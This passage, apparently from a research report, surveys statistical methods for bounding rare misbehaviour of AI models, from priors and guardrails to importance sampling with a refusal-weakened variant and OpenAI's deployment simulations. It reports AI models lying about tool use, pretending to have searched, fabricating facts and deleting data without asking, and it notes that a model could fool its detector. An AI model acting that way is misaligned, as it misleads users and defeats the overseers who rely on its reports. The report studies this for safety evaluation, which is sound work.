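Zhao and colleagues suggest basing a strong prior belief about a self-driving car on a simple safety subsystem that engineers can verify by conventional methods, such as one that stops the car. An AI developer could make a similar argument about a harm that simple software prevents, for example by cutting an agent off from the network. The argument is much harder to make about what a model will write, because nobody can verify a large neural network by conventional methods.

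The other obvious source of prior knowledge is a track record. In *Conservative Claims for the Probability of Perfection of a Software-based System*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2018) modelled a company that wants to claim that at least 90% of the programs its development process produces are free of faults. In a simplified example, the assessor starts with 5% doubt that the claim is true. Ten earlier programs that each passed 10,000 tests reduce the doubt to 2.1%. Raising that to a million tests each makes almost no difference, but 50 programs with 10,000 tests each reduce the doubt to 0.05%. AI developers have an enormous number of conversations but only a few earlier models, which is the less helpful combination. The calculation also treats the programs as independent products of one process, which is hard to defend for a company that changes its training methods and model sizes between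 releases.

A developer might instead use what it knows about the old model's failure rate as the prior for the new one. *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) shows that this is optimistic, even if the new model is certain to be at least as good. The improvements may have turned a system that fails often, which testing would reveal, into one that fails just rarely enough to pass. A clean test record is therefore weaker evidence about the new system, even though that system is better.

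In one example, the assessor believes that the old system fails about once in 1,000 uses on average. If the assessor applied the same belief to the new system, its average failure rate would be about one in 100,000 after 100,000 tests without a failure. The worst-case average is about three times as high if the assessor is certain that the new system is no worse than the old one, four times as high with 99% confidence, and nearly 14 times as high with 90% confidence. At 90% confidence, the worst-case average never falls below about one in 10,000, however many tests the new system passes.

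Even if a model has improved steadily from version to version, its latest update may have made it worse, as Zhao and colleagues point out.

### The dispute over priors

Defenders of priors say that estimating how likely a model is to be safe requires a prior. Zhao and colleagues argue that openly stating a modest belief is safer than picking a mathematically convenient prior that adds unjustified assumptions. They also think that discarding relevant knowledge may be unwise. This includes unfavorable evidence, since a developer that ignores frequent failures in earlier models may be too confident in the next one.

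An explicit prior also gives a company and its regulator something definite to argue about. Zhao and colleagues work through such a negotiation in their 2018 paper on similar programs. The two sides end up with doubts of 0.05% and 0.12% about the company's claim if they differ mildly on their inputs, but 0.05% and 11% if they differ widely on one input, the largest share of programs that could be faulty and still pass.

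Critics object to that sensitivity. In the table above, raising the prior confidence from 90% to 95% lowers the bound from 7,600 failures to 100, with no additional tests. Experts also have a poor record with very strong claims. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, says that expensive safety analyses by competent people are "so often wrong". Suppose 90% of newly certified airliner models have an accident at most once in 10 million flights, but the other 10% have one every 100 flights. A flight on a new model then has about a one in 1,000 chance of an accident, and almost all of that risk comes from the chance that the analysis was wrong. To limit the initial risk, Strigini recommends adding a weaker backup claim that would hold even if the main one failed.

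For very rare failures of AI models, the critics seem to have the better case. To be 90% confident from experience alone that an earlier model failed at most once in 10 million conversations, a developer would need about 23 million conversations, all graded and none containing a failure. It would then have to show that the new model is no worse. A large release produces enough conversations for the first step, but the second depends on how similar the two models are, which more conversations with the old model cannot establish. Prior knowledge is more useful for more common failures, where a moderate prior belief can greatly reduce the number of tests needed and those tests can still reveal that the belief was wrong.

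### When the true explanation is missing

Even the worst prior is only the worst among the possibilities that the assessor has considered. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) state this condition in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, which proposes a guardrail that checks each action before an AI system takes it. In *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, Bengio describes ordinary tests as spot checks that try to judge a system's general risk from special cases. The guardrail would instead estimate an upper bound on the probability that each action would cause harm.

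Bengio and colleagues illustrate the idea with a committee whose members hold different theories that fit the data equally well. One of them is right, but nobody knows which. A majority vote could overrule that member, while the highest estimate of harm from anyone on the committee cannot be lower than the correct one. In the mathematical version, the guardrail ranks theories by their probability given the data. It keeps each theory whose probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of that theory and all those ranked above it, and takes the highest estimate of harm among them. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true probability of harm never exceeds this estimate, provided that

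α < δ × the prior probability of the true theory.

If the true theory had a prior probability of zero, no α would satisfy the condition. If its prior probability was tiny, α must be tiny too, and the guardrail has to account for many far-fetched theories. Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrail in a simple game with ten actions and 1,024 possible settings, where too high a reward caused an explosion. If every setting has the same prior probability, a 95% guarantee requires α to be below about 5 in 100,000. The guardrail blocked almost every action when α was close to zero, and explosions were frequent when α was close to one.

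Even when the prior includes the true theory, the data may not identify it. Bengio and colleagues compare a theory that predicts when harm occurs with one that predicts when someone records harm. As long as the records are accurate, both theories predict the same data, so the data do not change the prior odds between them.

Similarly, suppose two models behave alike except in the 1% of conversations that the developer's tests left out, where one is safe and the other always fails. Both are equally likely to pass the 100,000 tests, so the likelihood ratio is exactly 1, and the odds between the two models after testing are the same as the odds the developer assumed beforehand.

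## Methods that estimate rare failures from fewer tests

When a model rarely fails, almost all the effort in a plain test goes to conversations that go well. Wu and Hilton (2024) note in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* that a test that finds no failures cannot distinguish a failure rate of one in 10 billion from one in 100 billion billion.

Several methods can estimate failure rates far below 3/n, the upper bound given by n tests without a failure. They either make failures more common during testing and correct for this in the estimate, or measure how close the model comes to failing. Each method relies on an assumption that plain testing does not need, and the accuracy of its estimate depends on how well that assumption holds.

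### Sampling from a less safe model

Language models usually choose each word partly at random, so the same request can get a refusal on one attempt and a harmful answer on the next. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), Angell, Singhal and colleagues sent 313 harmful requests to five small open models. When Meta's Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most probable next word, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When it chose words partly at random and answered each request 10,000 times, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of the requests. For Microsoft's Phi-4, the share rose from 1.0% to 27.1%.

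This brute-force approach takes more than three million answers per model. Importance sampling needs fewer. Testers collect answers from a less safe variant of the model, which fails often, and give each failure a weight that reflects how likely the original model was to produce the same answer. For a single request, the estimated failure rate of the original is

p̂ = (1/k) × Σ h(xᵢ) × P(xᵢ) / Q(xᵢ).

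Here x₁ to xₖ are the variant's answers, and h is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. P and Q are the probabilities that the original and the variant, respectively, give exactly a given answer. Testers with full access to both models can calculate these probabilities, because a language model computes a probability for every word it might write next. The estimate is correct on average as long as the variant can produce every failing answer that the original can.

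Suppose the original gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts and the variant gives one half the time, so that each harmful answer is 5,000 times as likely to come from the variant. Among 500 answers from the variant, about 250 are harmful. Each counts as 1/5,000 of a failure, so the total is 0.05 failures in 500 answers, an estimated rate of one in 10,000. The standard error is about 4.5% of that rate. Sampling the original directly would take five million answers to reach the same precision.

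Real savings are much smaller, because the variant raises the probability of some harmful answers far more than others, so a few large weights dominate the total. Angell and colleagues needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain sampling would, and could estimate rates of around one in 10,000 from 500 answers. They made a variant that refused fewer harmful requests by partly removing a pattern in the model's internal activity associated with refusing. Removing more of the pattern produced more harmful answers, but it also made the answers less like the original model's, which made the weights more uneven.

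They checked the estimates against 10,000 plain samples per request. This works well for a failure rate of one in 1,000, which should produce about ten failures. At a rate of one in 10,000, the samples contain no failures 37% of the time, and the comparison excludes requests with no failures in their samples. The paper also lists a rate of five in a trillion, which no plain test could confirm.

Testers can also mix the two models in varying proportions. In Qwen 3 4B, another small open model, the logarithm of the failure rate fell roughly in a straight line as the original model's share of the mixture rose. Testers can therefore measure the rate in mixtures that are mostly the less safe variant, where failures are common, and extend the line to the original model. Among harmful requests that the model had declined 100 times out of 100, this method could pick out those it would answer at least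 once in 100,000 attempts. It did so as well as plain sampling, using as little as one-thirtieth of the samples. This shows that the method ranks requests well, which is easier than estimating their rates accurately. The line may also bend for other models or behaviours.

Both methods can miss failures that the variant does not share. Suppose the original model fails in two ways:

| Kind of failure | Rate in the original | Rate in the variant | Weight of one failure |
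|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 2 | 1/50,000 |
| B | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a million | 100 |

The true failure rate is 11 in 100,000. A sample of 500 answers from the variant will contain about 250 failures of kind A and, 1,999 times out of 2,000, none of kind B. The estimate is then about 1 in 100,000, which is 11 times too low, yet it looks precise because its 95% interval is only roughly 0.9 to 1.1 in 100,000. In the one sample in 2,000 that does contain a failure of kind B, that failure counts as 100 and raises the estimate to about 20%. These rare high estimates make the average right, even though nearly all the estimates are far too low.

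*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls this problem "under-coverage". Testers commonly stop sampling once the estimated variance is small enough, but this check does not detect under-coverage. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015) proved in *The sample size required in importance sampling* that the check will probably pass after a number of samples that depends only on the chosen tolerance, however badly the two distributions match.

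A better sampler would reduce the risk. *PosteriorBench* (2026) tests methods for drawing probable transcripts in which a model shows a given rare behaviour, such as profanity or switching languages. An ideal sampler would draw failures in the same proportions as the original model produces them. Every weight would then equal the failure rate, so a single sample would be enough to estimate it. But to confirm that a sampler is ideal, testers would have to know all the ways the model fails.

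Each of these estimates also applies to only one wording of a request. Angell and colleagues had another model rephrase each request 25 times, without trying to get around safeguards. Phi-4 gave a harmful answer to one question on spreading xenophobia about once in a million attempts, but it gave a harmful answer to one rephrasing of it 19% of the time.

### Splitting a rare failure into steps

A one-in-a-million failure is easier to measure if the model reaches it through a series of milder ones. Suppose testers can score every response for severity. They find the score that one response in ten exceeds, then the higher score that one in ten of those exceeds, and so on. Six steps of one in ten make one in a million:

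P(failure) = P(F₁) × P(F₂ given F₁) × … × P(F₆ given F₅) = 0.1⁶.

F₁ to F₆ are increasingly severe events, and F₆ is the failure itself. Engineers call this method subset simulation. Testers start with, say, 1,000 random prompts and keep the 100 with the most severe responses. They make small random changes to those prompts until they have 1,000 again, rejecting any change that takes the response below the current severity threshold. Then they raise the threshold and repeat.

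Six stages take 5,500 prompts in total, with 900 new prompts at each stage after the first. If the samples at each stage were independent, the standard error would be about 23% of the rate. Plain sampling would need more than 18 million prompts for that precision. The real error is larger, because prompts that descend from the same parent resemble each other.

Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, apply subset simulation to language models with a method called RareTrap. It needs only the ability to send prompts and read responses, so outsiders can use it on commercial models. They tested for two failures that come in degrees, extremely long output and endless repetition. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 set to high reasoning effort, an estimated one in ten responses passed 878 tokens (words or parts of words), one in ten of those passed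 1,719, one in ten of those passed 8,118, and about one in three of those reached the target of 20,000. Multiplied together, these fractions give a rate of 3.35 in 10,000. The estimate took 3,700 prompts, and plain sampling with that many prompts would have found about one response that long.

These rates depend heavily on where the prompts come from. RareTrap uses a second model to turn random numbers into strings of 40 tokens, and changing that model shifted some estimates by up to two orders of magnitude. Eshra and colleagues therefore advise treating the probabilities as reference measures for comparing models, "not as estimates of deployment prevalence".

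RareTrap's accuracy is also claimed only for the range where it was compared with plain sampling. In all four comparisons, the average of five RareTrap runs fell within plain sampling's 95% interval. The lowest rate in the main results is about 2 in 10,000, so the method has not been shown to work at one in a million.

The method also assumes that milder failures lead to the severe one. Response length fits this assumption fairly well, because a response has to pass 8,000 tokens on its way to 20,000. Many harmful behaviours may not fit it. If a model misbehaves only when a prompt contains a particular phrase, prompts with a similar phrase may get ordinary responses. The testers would then keep the prompts that scored highest for unrelated reasons, and could conclude that the failure was almost impossible.

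Splitting can also work within a single answer. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, generate many answers at once and pause at intervals to shift effort towards the unfinished answers that seem most likely to end in failure. All the text comes from the original model, so testers do not need a less safe variant. They still need a way to recognise which unfinished answers are likely to fail, and they will rarely see a failure that starts like an ordinary answer.

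Parulekar and Liu (2026) ran the most demanding check of splitting at very low rates in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*. They estimated how often tiny language models would pick particular next tokens, with true rates between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. They measured the true rates with about 4.3 billion plain samples, which was possible only because the models had at most four layers. Importance sampling over inputs often found no examples of the rarest tokens and returned zero. A method from Wu and Hilton that recombines parts of the model's internal activity avoided zeros but tended to overestimate. Splitting came closest to the true rates on average, but some of its estimates were far too low because the assumed distribution of internal activity did not match the real one in the tails.

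Parulekar and Liu suggest that safety auditors may prefer the method that overestimates. That is sensible if they have to choose a single number, but a method that tends to overestimate doesn't guarantee an upper bound. Parulekar and Liu could measure the size of the bias only because the models were small enough to test exhaustively.

### Extrapolating from the worst queries

The third approach uses the most dangerous queries in a small test to predict failures in a large release. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) defines a query's elicitation probability as the chance that one randomly generated answer to it shows the behaviour in question. A query that the model has refused 100 times may still have an elicitation probability of one in 10,000. Measuring these probabilities can therefore reveal risk even if no answer in the test shows the behaviour.

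The highest elicitation probability among n queries is the worst-query risk. To forecast it, Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability p to a score,

ψ = −log(−log p),

which rises as p rises. Let S(ψ) be the share of queries that score above ψ. According to extreme value theory, the highest values in large samples from many different distributions follow one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assume that the scores follow the Gumbel pattern, in which the logarithm of S is close to a straight line at high scores:

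log S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b, where a is negative.

One query in n exceeds the score at which S(ψ) = 1/n. Substituting this into the line gives

ψₙ = −(log n + b) / a.

The method estimates a and b by fitting a line to the ten highest scores in the test, calculates ψₙ for the size of the release, and converts it back to a probability.

In a hypothetical test of 1,000 queries, the worst 1% have elicitation probabilities of at least one in a million, and the single worst has one in 10,000. The base-ten logarithm of the probability goes from −6 for the worst 1 in 100 to −4 for the worst 1 in 1,000, so it is divided by 1.5. If ψ follows a straight line, the logarithm is divided by 1.5 again each time the number of queries grows tenfold, giving −2.7 for the worst of 10,000 queries and −1.8 for the worst of 100,000. The worst of 100,000 queries is therefore forecast to produce the behaviour about 1.7% of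 the time.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological subjects. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the risk of the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time. Forecasts from a simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, were too low 72% of the time.

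These forecasts are useful, but they would fail as 95% upper bounds, which can be too low at most 5% of the time. A developer could add a safety margin, but it would have to be very large. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude. Since 72% of the forecasts were within one order of magnitude, the other 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 orders on average, a factor of about 3,000, in one direction or the other. Jones and colleagues list uncertainty estimates as future work.

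A line through ten points also can't show whether the tail bends beyond them. Suppose one query in 100,000 uses a trick that makes the model fail 90% of the time. A test of 1,000 queries has a 1% chance of including one, and without it the fitted line reflects only how the model responds to ordinary attempts. A release that receives a billion queries would get about 10,000 that use the trick. The experiments covered deployments up to 1,000 times larger than the test and drew both sets of queries from the same source. Going from 100,000 test conversations to a billion would mean extrapolating to a deployment 10,000 times larger, with no way to check the line in between.

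The worst-query risk also differs from the misbehaviour rate. The expected number of failures in a release depends on the average elicitation probability, and many queries with small probabilities can together cause more failures than one dangerous query. Jones and colleagues also used 1,000 test queries to forecast the chance of at least one failure across all queries, with an average error of 1.3 orders of magnitude.

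Most of their experiments measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which a model can compute without generating any answers. Harmful answers can take many forms, so Angell and colleagues instead used importance sampling to estimate the probability of any harmful answer. Using 30% of their rephrased requests, they accurately predicted the worst-case risk in the other 70%. But the split was random, so rephrasings of the same request could appear in both groups, which makes the prediction easier than it would be for new requests.

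### Estimates without a failing example

The Alignment Research Center is looking for ways to estimate the probability of a catastrophe without finding any input that causes one. Its paper *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* gives a simple example. Suppose an output is catastrophic exactly when 20 internal features are all active, and each is active 1% of the time. If the features are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is 0.01²⁰, or one in 10⁴⁰, which is far too small to estimate by sampling.

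The weak point of this calculation is its assumption that features are independent. The same assumption was the weak point for separately written versions of a program, and features inside one network are even more likely to be related. ARC proposes modeling how the distribution of activity changes from one layer of the network to the next, including some of the relationships between features. In the same essay, ARC acknowledges that this approach had not yet beaten importance sampling in experiments.

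*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) reports progress on basic neural networks with random weights. Its algorithms draw no samples, yet in some cases they are more than 100 times as efficient as sampling, and their advantage grows as the event becomes rarer. Trained networks have structure that random weights lack, so the result doesn't carry over to language models. ARC's researchers conjecture that for anything random sampling can estimate, some algorithm that uses the network's structure can do at least as well. The talk *Low probability estimation* calls this the "matching sampling principle".

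Even a perfect calculation would give only the probability that an automatic detector reports a catastrophe. Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* points out that a model smarter than its detector could find ways to fool it. The estimate would then be too low, just as a test underestimates the failure rate when its grader misses failures.

### Certified bounds for physical systems

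Importance sampling can produce a valid upper bound on the failure rate if testers cap the weight of any one failure. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues, 2026) derives such a bound for control systems such as cruise control and drones.

Testers first search a simulator for conditions in which the system tends to fail, such as a short distance to the car in front. They then draw a share α of the tests from those conditions and the rest from normal operation. Each failure's weight is the probability of its conditions in normal operation divided by their probability in the test mix. Because a share 1 − α of the mix always comes from normal operation, no weight can exceed W = 1/(1 − α). If half the tests come from each source, the maximum weight is 2, whereas one unexpected failure had a weight of 100 in the earlier example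 with two kinds of failure.

With N tests and a confidence level of 1 − β, the upper bound is

Z̄ + √(2V ln(2/β) / N) + 7W ln(2/β) / (3(N − 1)),

where Z̄ is the average weighted number of failures per test and V is its variance in the sample. The second term shrinks if the testers have found the right region, because the weighted results then vary less. For a simulated drone with a true failure rate of about 1.37%, a million tests gave an upper bound of 1.38%, compared with 1.43% from plain sampling.

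The gain disappears when the tests find no failures. The first two terms are then zero, and at 95% confidence the third is at least 8.6/N, nearly three times as high as the rule of three. A sharper inequality than the one behind the formula would remove part of the excess, but it could not bring the bound below 3/N. If half of 100,000 tests come from the suspected region, only the other 50,000 can reveal failures elsewhere, and a clean record cannot rule out such failures at rates below about 6 in 100,000. A valid bound can go lower only if someone can show there are no failures outside the suspected region.

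To calculate the weights, testers also need to know the operating distribution, which is how often each condition occurs in normal use. For cruise control, engineers can describe the conditions with a few numbers, such as speed and distance, and estimate how often each combination occurs. Dietrich and colleagues assumed a distribution for each of their two simulated systems. DNV's *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI* states that the guarantee holds only if the operating distribution is appropriate and the simulator or test setup is close enough to the real system.

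For a language model, the developer has half of this information, because it can calculate how likely the model is to give any particular answer to a fixed request. It could therefore cap the weights in the same way, by drawing half of the answers entirely from the original model and half entirely from the less safe variant. Angell and colleagues instead mix the two models at every token, which limits the weights much less. If the original model contributes half of the probability at each token, the weight of a 100-token answer can be as high as 2¹⁰⁰.

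With the better mix, a developer could calculate a valid upper bound on the failure rate for one request. To bound the failure rate across a whole release, the developer would also need to know how often users will send each request, which nobody knows before release.

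## From test conditions to actual use

The test record, with no failures, gives an upper bound of 3 failures in 100,000 only for conversations drawn from the same mix as the tests. The bound for a whole release also depends on how much of real use the tests left out and how badly the model could behave in those cases.

### How untested use widens the range

Untested conversations widen the range in the same way as missing answers in a survey. If they make up a share s of real use, and the misbehaviour rate in the rest is at most r, then

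overall rate ≤ (1 − s)r + s.

With s at 1% and r at 3 in 100,000, the upper bound is 0.99 × 0.00003 + 0.01, or about 1.003%, which is more than 300 times the sampling bound. If the developer ran 100 million clean tests instead of 100,000, r would fall by a factor of 1,000, but the overall bound would drop only from 1.003% to 1.000%.

To lower the bound further, the developer has to limit the rate in the untested share. If that rate is at most c, the bound becomes (1 − s)r + sc. The table gives this bound per 100,000 conversations, with r at 3 in 100,000.

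| Untested share of real use | No limit on the untested rate | Untested rate at most 1% | Untested rate at most 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 103 | 4.0 | 3.1 |
| 1% | 1,003 | 13 | 4.0 |
| 10% | 10,003 | 103 | 13 |

Even a loose cap on how much more often the model misbehaves in untested use helps a lot. If 1% of use is untested and the model misbehaves there at most 100 times as often as elsewhere, the overall bound only roughly doubles.

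The most convincing way to justify a cap is to test the missing kinds of conversation. By the rule of three, 1,000 clean tests drawn from them give a cap of 0.3%. This lowers the overall bound to about 6 in 100,000, or 7 in 100,000 if the developer wants 95% confidence in both parts at once. Another 100 million tests of the old kind could not lower it that far. A developer could also argue from a safeguard that blocks a certain output whatever the user asks, or from earlier models whose rates never differed much between kinds of use. The second argument is weaker, since testers may have missed a kind of conversation because it is unusual. The share s is also an estimate, usually based on past use, which cannot include things that people will start doing only once the new model makes them possible.

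Tests can also cover every kind of conversation but in the wrong proportions. If no kind is more than W times as common in real use as in the tests, the failure rate in real use is at most W times the rate on the test mix. Suppose medical questions make up 0.1% of the tests and 1% of real use, and nothing else is as badly underrepresented. Then W is 10, and the bound rises from 3 to 30 in 100,000. Testers who know both mixes can improve on this bound by reweighting their results to match real use, but they need a record of what users send.

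### Replaying real conversations

Companies with an earlier model on the market have such a record. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, uses its record to run what its researchers call deployment simulation. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, gives the fullest account.

The researchers start with a random sample of user messages from recent conversations with the old model. They cut each conversation off after the sampled message, and the new model writes the next reply. An automatic grader, itself a language model, checks the reply for each kind of misbehaviour, and the share of bad replies is the forecast for the new model. After release, the same grader with the same instructions checks a sample of the new model's real conversations. A side benefit is that the new model rarely recognises the replayed conversations as tests.

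The study used about 1.3 million conversations from the releases of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, between August 2025 and March 2026. For GPT-5.4 it covered 20 categories. Eleven were kinds of disallowed content, such as harassment or praise for extremists, and the other nine mostly concerned dishonest or evasive behaviour, such as inventing a tool's results. All rates are per reply, so a billion conversations with several replies each would contain several times as many failures as a billion replies.

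Williams and colleagues registered their first forecasts for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, before its release. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after release but before anyone on the team had looked at the production results. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective.

### How accurate the forecasts were

The easiest thing to forecast is whether a misbehaviour will become more or less common. For nine categories of disallowed content, Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with OpenAI's set of "challenging prompts", which come from conversations where earlier models misbehaved. In 13 cases over three releases, the production rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them, and the challenging prompts in seven. The simulation wrongly predicted that sexual content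 would become rarer in GPT-5.2, where the rate rose from 53 to 89 per 100,000 replies.

Thirteen cases are a small sample. Even if they were independent, the exact 95% interval for a success rate of 12 out of 13 would run from 64% to 99.8%. A developer also doesn't know before release which rates will change a lot. Across all 27 changes, large and small, the simulation was right 20 times and the challenging prompts were right 16 times.

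Failure rates on the challenging prompts can mislead because those prompts don't represent actual use. GPT-5.4 failed on 5.7% of the prompts about hate, while graders found hateful content in 0.039% of its real replies. This gap would be harmless if the ratio between the two rates were constant, but the rates can move in opposite directions. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, the failure rate on prompts about violent wrongdoing rose from 1.8% to 4.1%, while the production rate fell from 0.035% to 0.020%. Part of that rise may have been noise, which more prompts of the same kind would have removed, but the mix of prompts would still have differed from the mix in actual use.

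Forecasting the rate itself is harder. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across the releases. For GPT-5.4, 15 of the 20 forecasts were within a factor of 2 of the actual rate and 19 were within a factor of 5. The five forecasts that missed by more than a factor of 2 were all too low. The table shows some of the best and worst forecasts, in bad replies per 100,000.

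| Misbehaviour | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Previous model's rate | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent wrongdoing | 15.9 | 25.0 | 15.9 |
| Lying about tools | 198.2 | 65.0 | 206.8 |
| Fabricated facts | 127.2 | 267.7 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 10.6 | 12.6 | 32.1 |
| Extremism | 1.3 | 0.9 | 4.6 |
| Calculator hacking | 1.7 | 11.0 | 35.2 |

Calculator hacking means that the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The forecast rate of 1.7 in 100,000 was too low by a factor of 21. The study had roughly 200,000 conversations from GPT-5.2, in which that rate corresponds to only about three cases, so some of the error could be due to chance. But the exact 95% interval for three cases in 200,000 ends at about 4.4 in 100,000, which is still too low by a factor of eight.

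Williams and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.91 between the logarithms of the forecast and actual rates, over 60 forecasts. This correlation is a poor measure of the size of the errors, because the rates vary by a factor of more than 100. It would be 1 even if every forecast were a fifth of the actual rate.

The hardest forecast to beat assumed that GPT-5.4 would misbehave in each category exactly as often as GPT-5.2 had in production. The team scored each forecast by how improbable it made the number of bad replies that graders later counted. The simulation scored better in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66 for the hypothesis that it would be better). Even without the calculator hacking category, the total would still have slightly favoured the forecast based on GPT-5.2's rates.

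The simulation did better where behaviour had changed more. By the simpler measure of how many times too high or too low a forecast was, it beat the previous model's rate in eight of the 11 categories that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only three of the nine that changed less. Lying about tools became three times as common with GPT-5.4, and the simulation predicted this almost exactly. Its advantage over the challenging prompts is less certain than it first looked. After seeing the results, the team found and corrected a mistake that had made the challenging prompts look worse, which raised the p-value for the comparison from 0.006 to 0.047. The team says this result should no longer count as confirmatory.

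### Where the errors came from

A replayed conversation can differ from a real one in two ways. The conditions may differ, for example because a search tool returns something else, and users of the new model may start different conversations from users of the old one. After release, the team could separate the two by also replaying GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4:

forecast / actual rate = (replay of new conversations / actual rate) × (replay of old conversations / replay of new conversations).

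The first factor measures errors in the simulated conditions, because the model and the conversations are the same on both sides. The second measures the change in conversations, and the two can partly cancel out.

Most of the largest errors came from the simulated conditions. With a perfect simulation, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that the software they used to generate replies differed from the software that serves real users, which they have since fixed. This is encouraging because engineers can improve a simulation more easily than they can predict what users will do. But they made this diagnosis afterwards, from one release in which the new model was not very different from the old one. They warn against reading it as evidence that the method would still work after a large change in what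 models can do.

A developer can check the simulated conditions before release by running the old model on its own past conversations. In the system card for GPT-5.6, the safety document published with that model, OpenAI reports that when it ran this check on GPT-5.5, the median error was a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour. Several of the errors for misaligned behaviour were too large to be noise. OpenAI had also made forecasts for GPT-5.5, but it then changed the simulation and could not fairly compare them with the production rates, so the release that followed the blind test did not provide a second test.

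For GPT-5.6, OpenAI forecasts the change from the old model to the new by comparing simulations of the two. If the simulation misses the same fraction of bad replies for both models, the error cancels. Applied to the published GPT-5.4 figures, this correction would have reduced the error for harassment from a factor of 1.7 to 1.2, but increased it for non-violent wrongdoing from 1.05 to 1.4. The simulation of GPT-5.6 also found no calculator hacking, but an earlier version of the simulation had caught only about one in 20 cases. Unless the improvements fixed that problem, finding none is weaker evidence than one would expect from the number of replies.

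OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) had already warned of "sometimes significant biases" in the estimates. It also suggested that an apparent rise in fabricated facts might be a false alarm caused by removing personal details from the conversations. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT 5.5*, replied that a developer without time to investigate such a flaw has to assume the worst case until it does. That is right in principle, because an honest range has to allow for an unexplained bias. But the literal worst case is a rate of 100%. A more useful rule would be to widen the range by the largest error the same simulation has made before.

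### What the simulation leaves out

The study covered only ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their conversations to improve its models. It excluded Temporary Chats, conversations with attached files, ChatGPT Enterprise customers, OpenAI staff, developers using the API, and the coding agent Codex. People may well choose Temporary Chats for sensitive subjects, and coding agents can do damage that isn't possible in a chat.

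The bound for untested use applies to all this traffic. If, for example, it makes up 30% of replies and the rate in the other 70% is 35 in 100,000, the overall rate could be anywhere from about 25 in 100,000 to just over 30%. If someone could show that the rate in the excluded traffic is at most ten times the rate in the rest, the upper end would fall to about 130 in 100,000.

Coding agents are harder to simulate because one task can involve hundreds of tool calls that read or change files and other systems. Letting an unreleased model act on the real systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues instead had a second model simulate the tools' responses, using about 120,000 tasks by OpenAI staff. They gave this second model a copy of the code as it stood at the time, the original conversation, examples of past tool responses and read-only access to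 online services. A judge model was then shown a real and a simulated version and had to pick the real one. It chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time without these aids and 49.5% of the time with them, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

This shows that most simulated tasks look real to the judge, but serious misbehaviour happens in very few tasks, and the simulation could be wrong in those. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a simulation of 54,218 internal coding tasks. In 34 of them, a monitor flagged an action that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without asking. The previous model had 73 such flags. Allowing only for sampling error, the range for Astra's rate is about 43 to 88 in 100,000 tasks. OpenAI cautions that the results do not directly measure safety outside the company, because customers use the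 model differently from staff. Outside customers therefore can't rely on that range, and adding more internal tasks wouldn't change this.

A simulation can also miss a kind of misbehaviour that nobody thought to look for. Williams and colleagues had an automatic auditor search about 700,000 of GPT-5.4's real replies for new kinds of misaligned behaviour, and it found none. They assumed that the auditor would catch anything that occurred at least ten times and that there were at most ten new kinds to find, which let them rule out any new kind more common than 2.9 in 100,000 replies. The rule of three would give 0.43 in 100,000 for a behaviour that the auditor can recognise from a single example, and the higher figure allows for an auditor that needs several. The evidence for the first assumption is thin. The same kind of audit on a simulation would have discovered calculator hacking before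 the release of GPT-5.1, but that was a fairly common behaviour and the only new one the team knew of when they checked in retrospect.

### Rates that change from week to week

A model's misbehaviour rate also varies from week to week after release. Williams and colleagues found that the median variation under the same model was larger than the median change from one model to the next. A new model made more difference than week-to-week variation only in the most variable quarter of categories. Some of the variation under the same model came from OpenAI, which updates its models' standing instructions and makes other adjustments after release, so the comparison does not isolate changes in what users do.

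A forecast therefore needs to specify a period as well as a unit. The registered forecasts for GPT-5.4 covered a two-week window that began seven days after release, and an interval that holds for those two weeks may not hold six months later. Sampling more conversations from the same weeks doesn't solve this problem. A range for a model's whole life has to include the swings that earlier models showed over a similar time.

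The same finding suggests a way to improve the forecasts. The team had sampled conversations from a long period of past use to cover more kinds of conversation and even out seasonal changes, but its later analysis suggested that using the most recent conversations would have made the forecasts more accurate.

### Forecasts from public conversations

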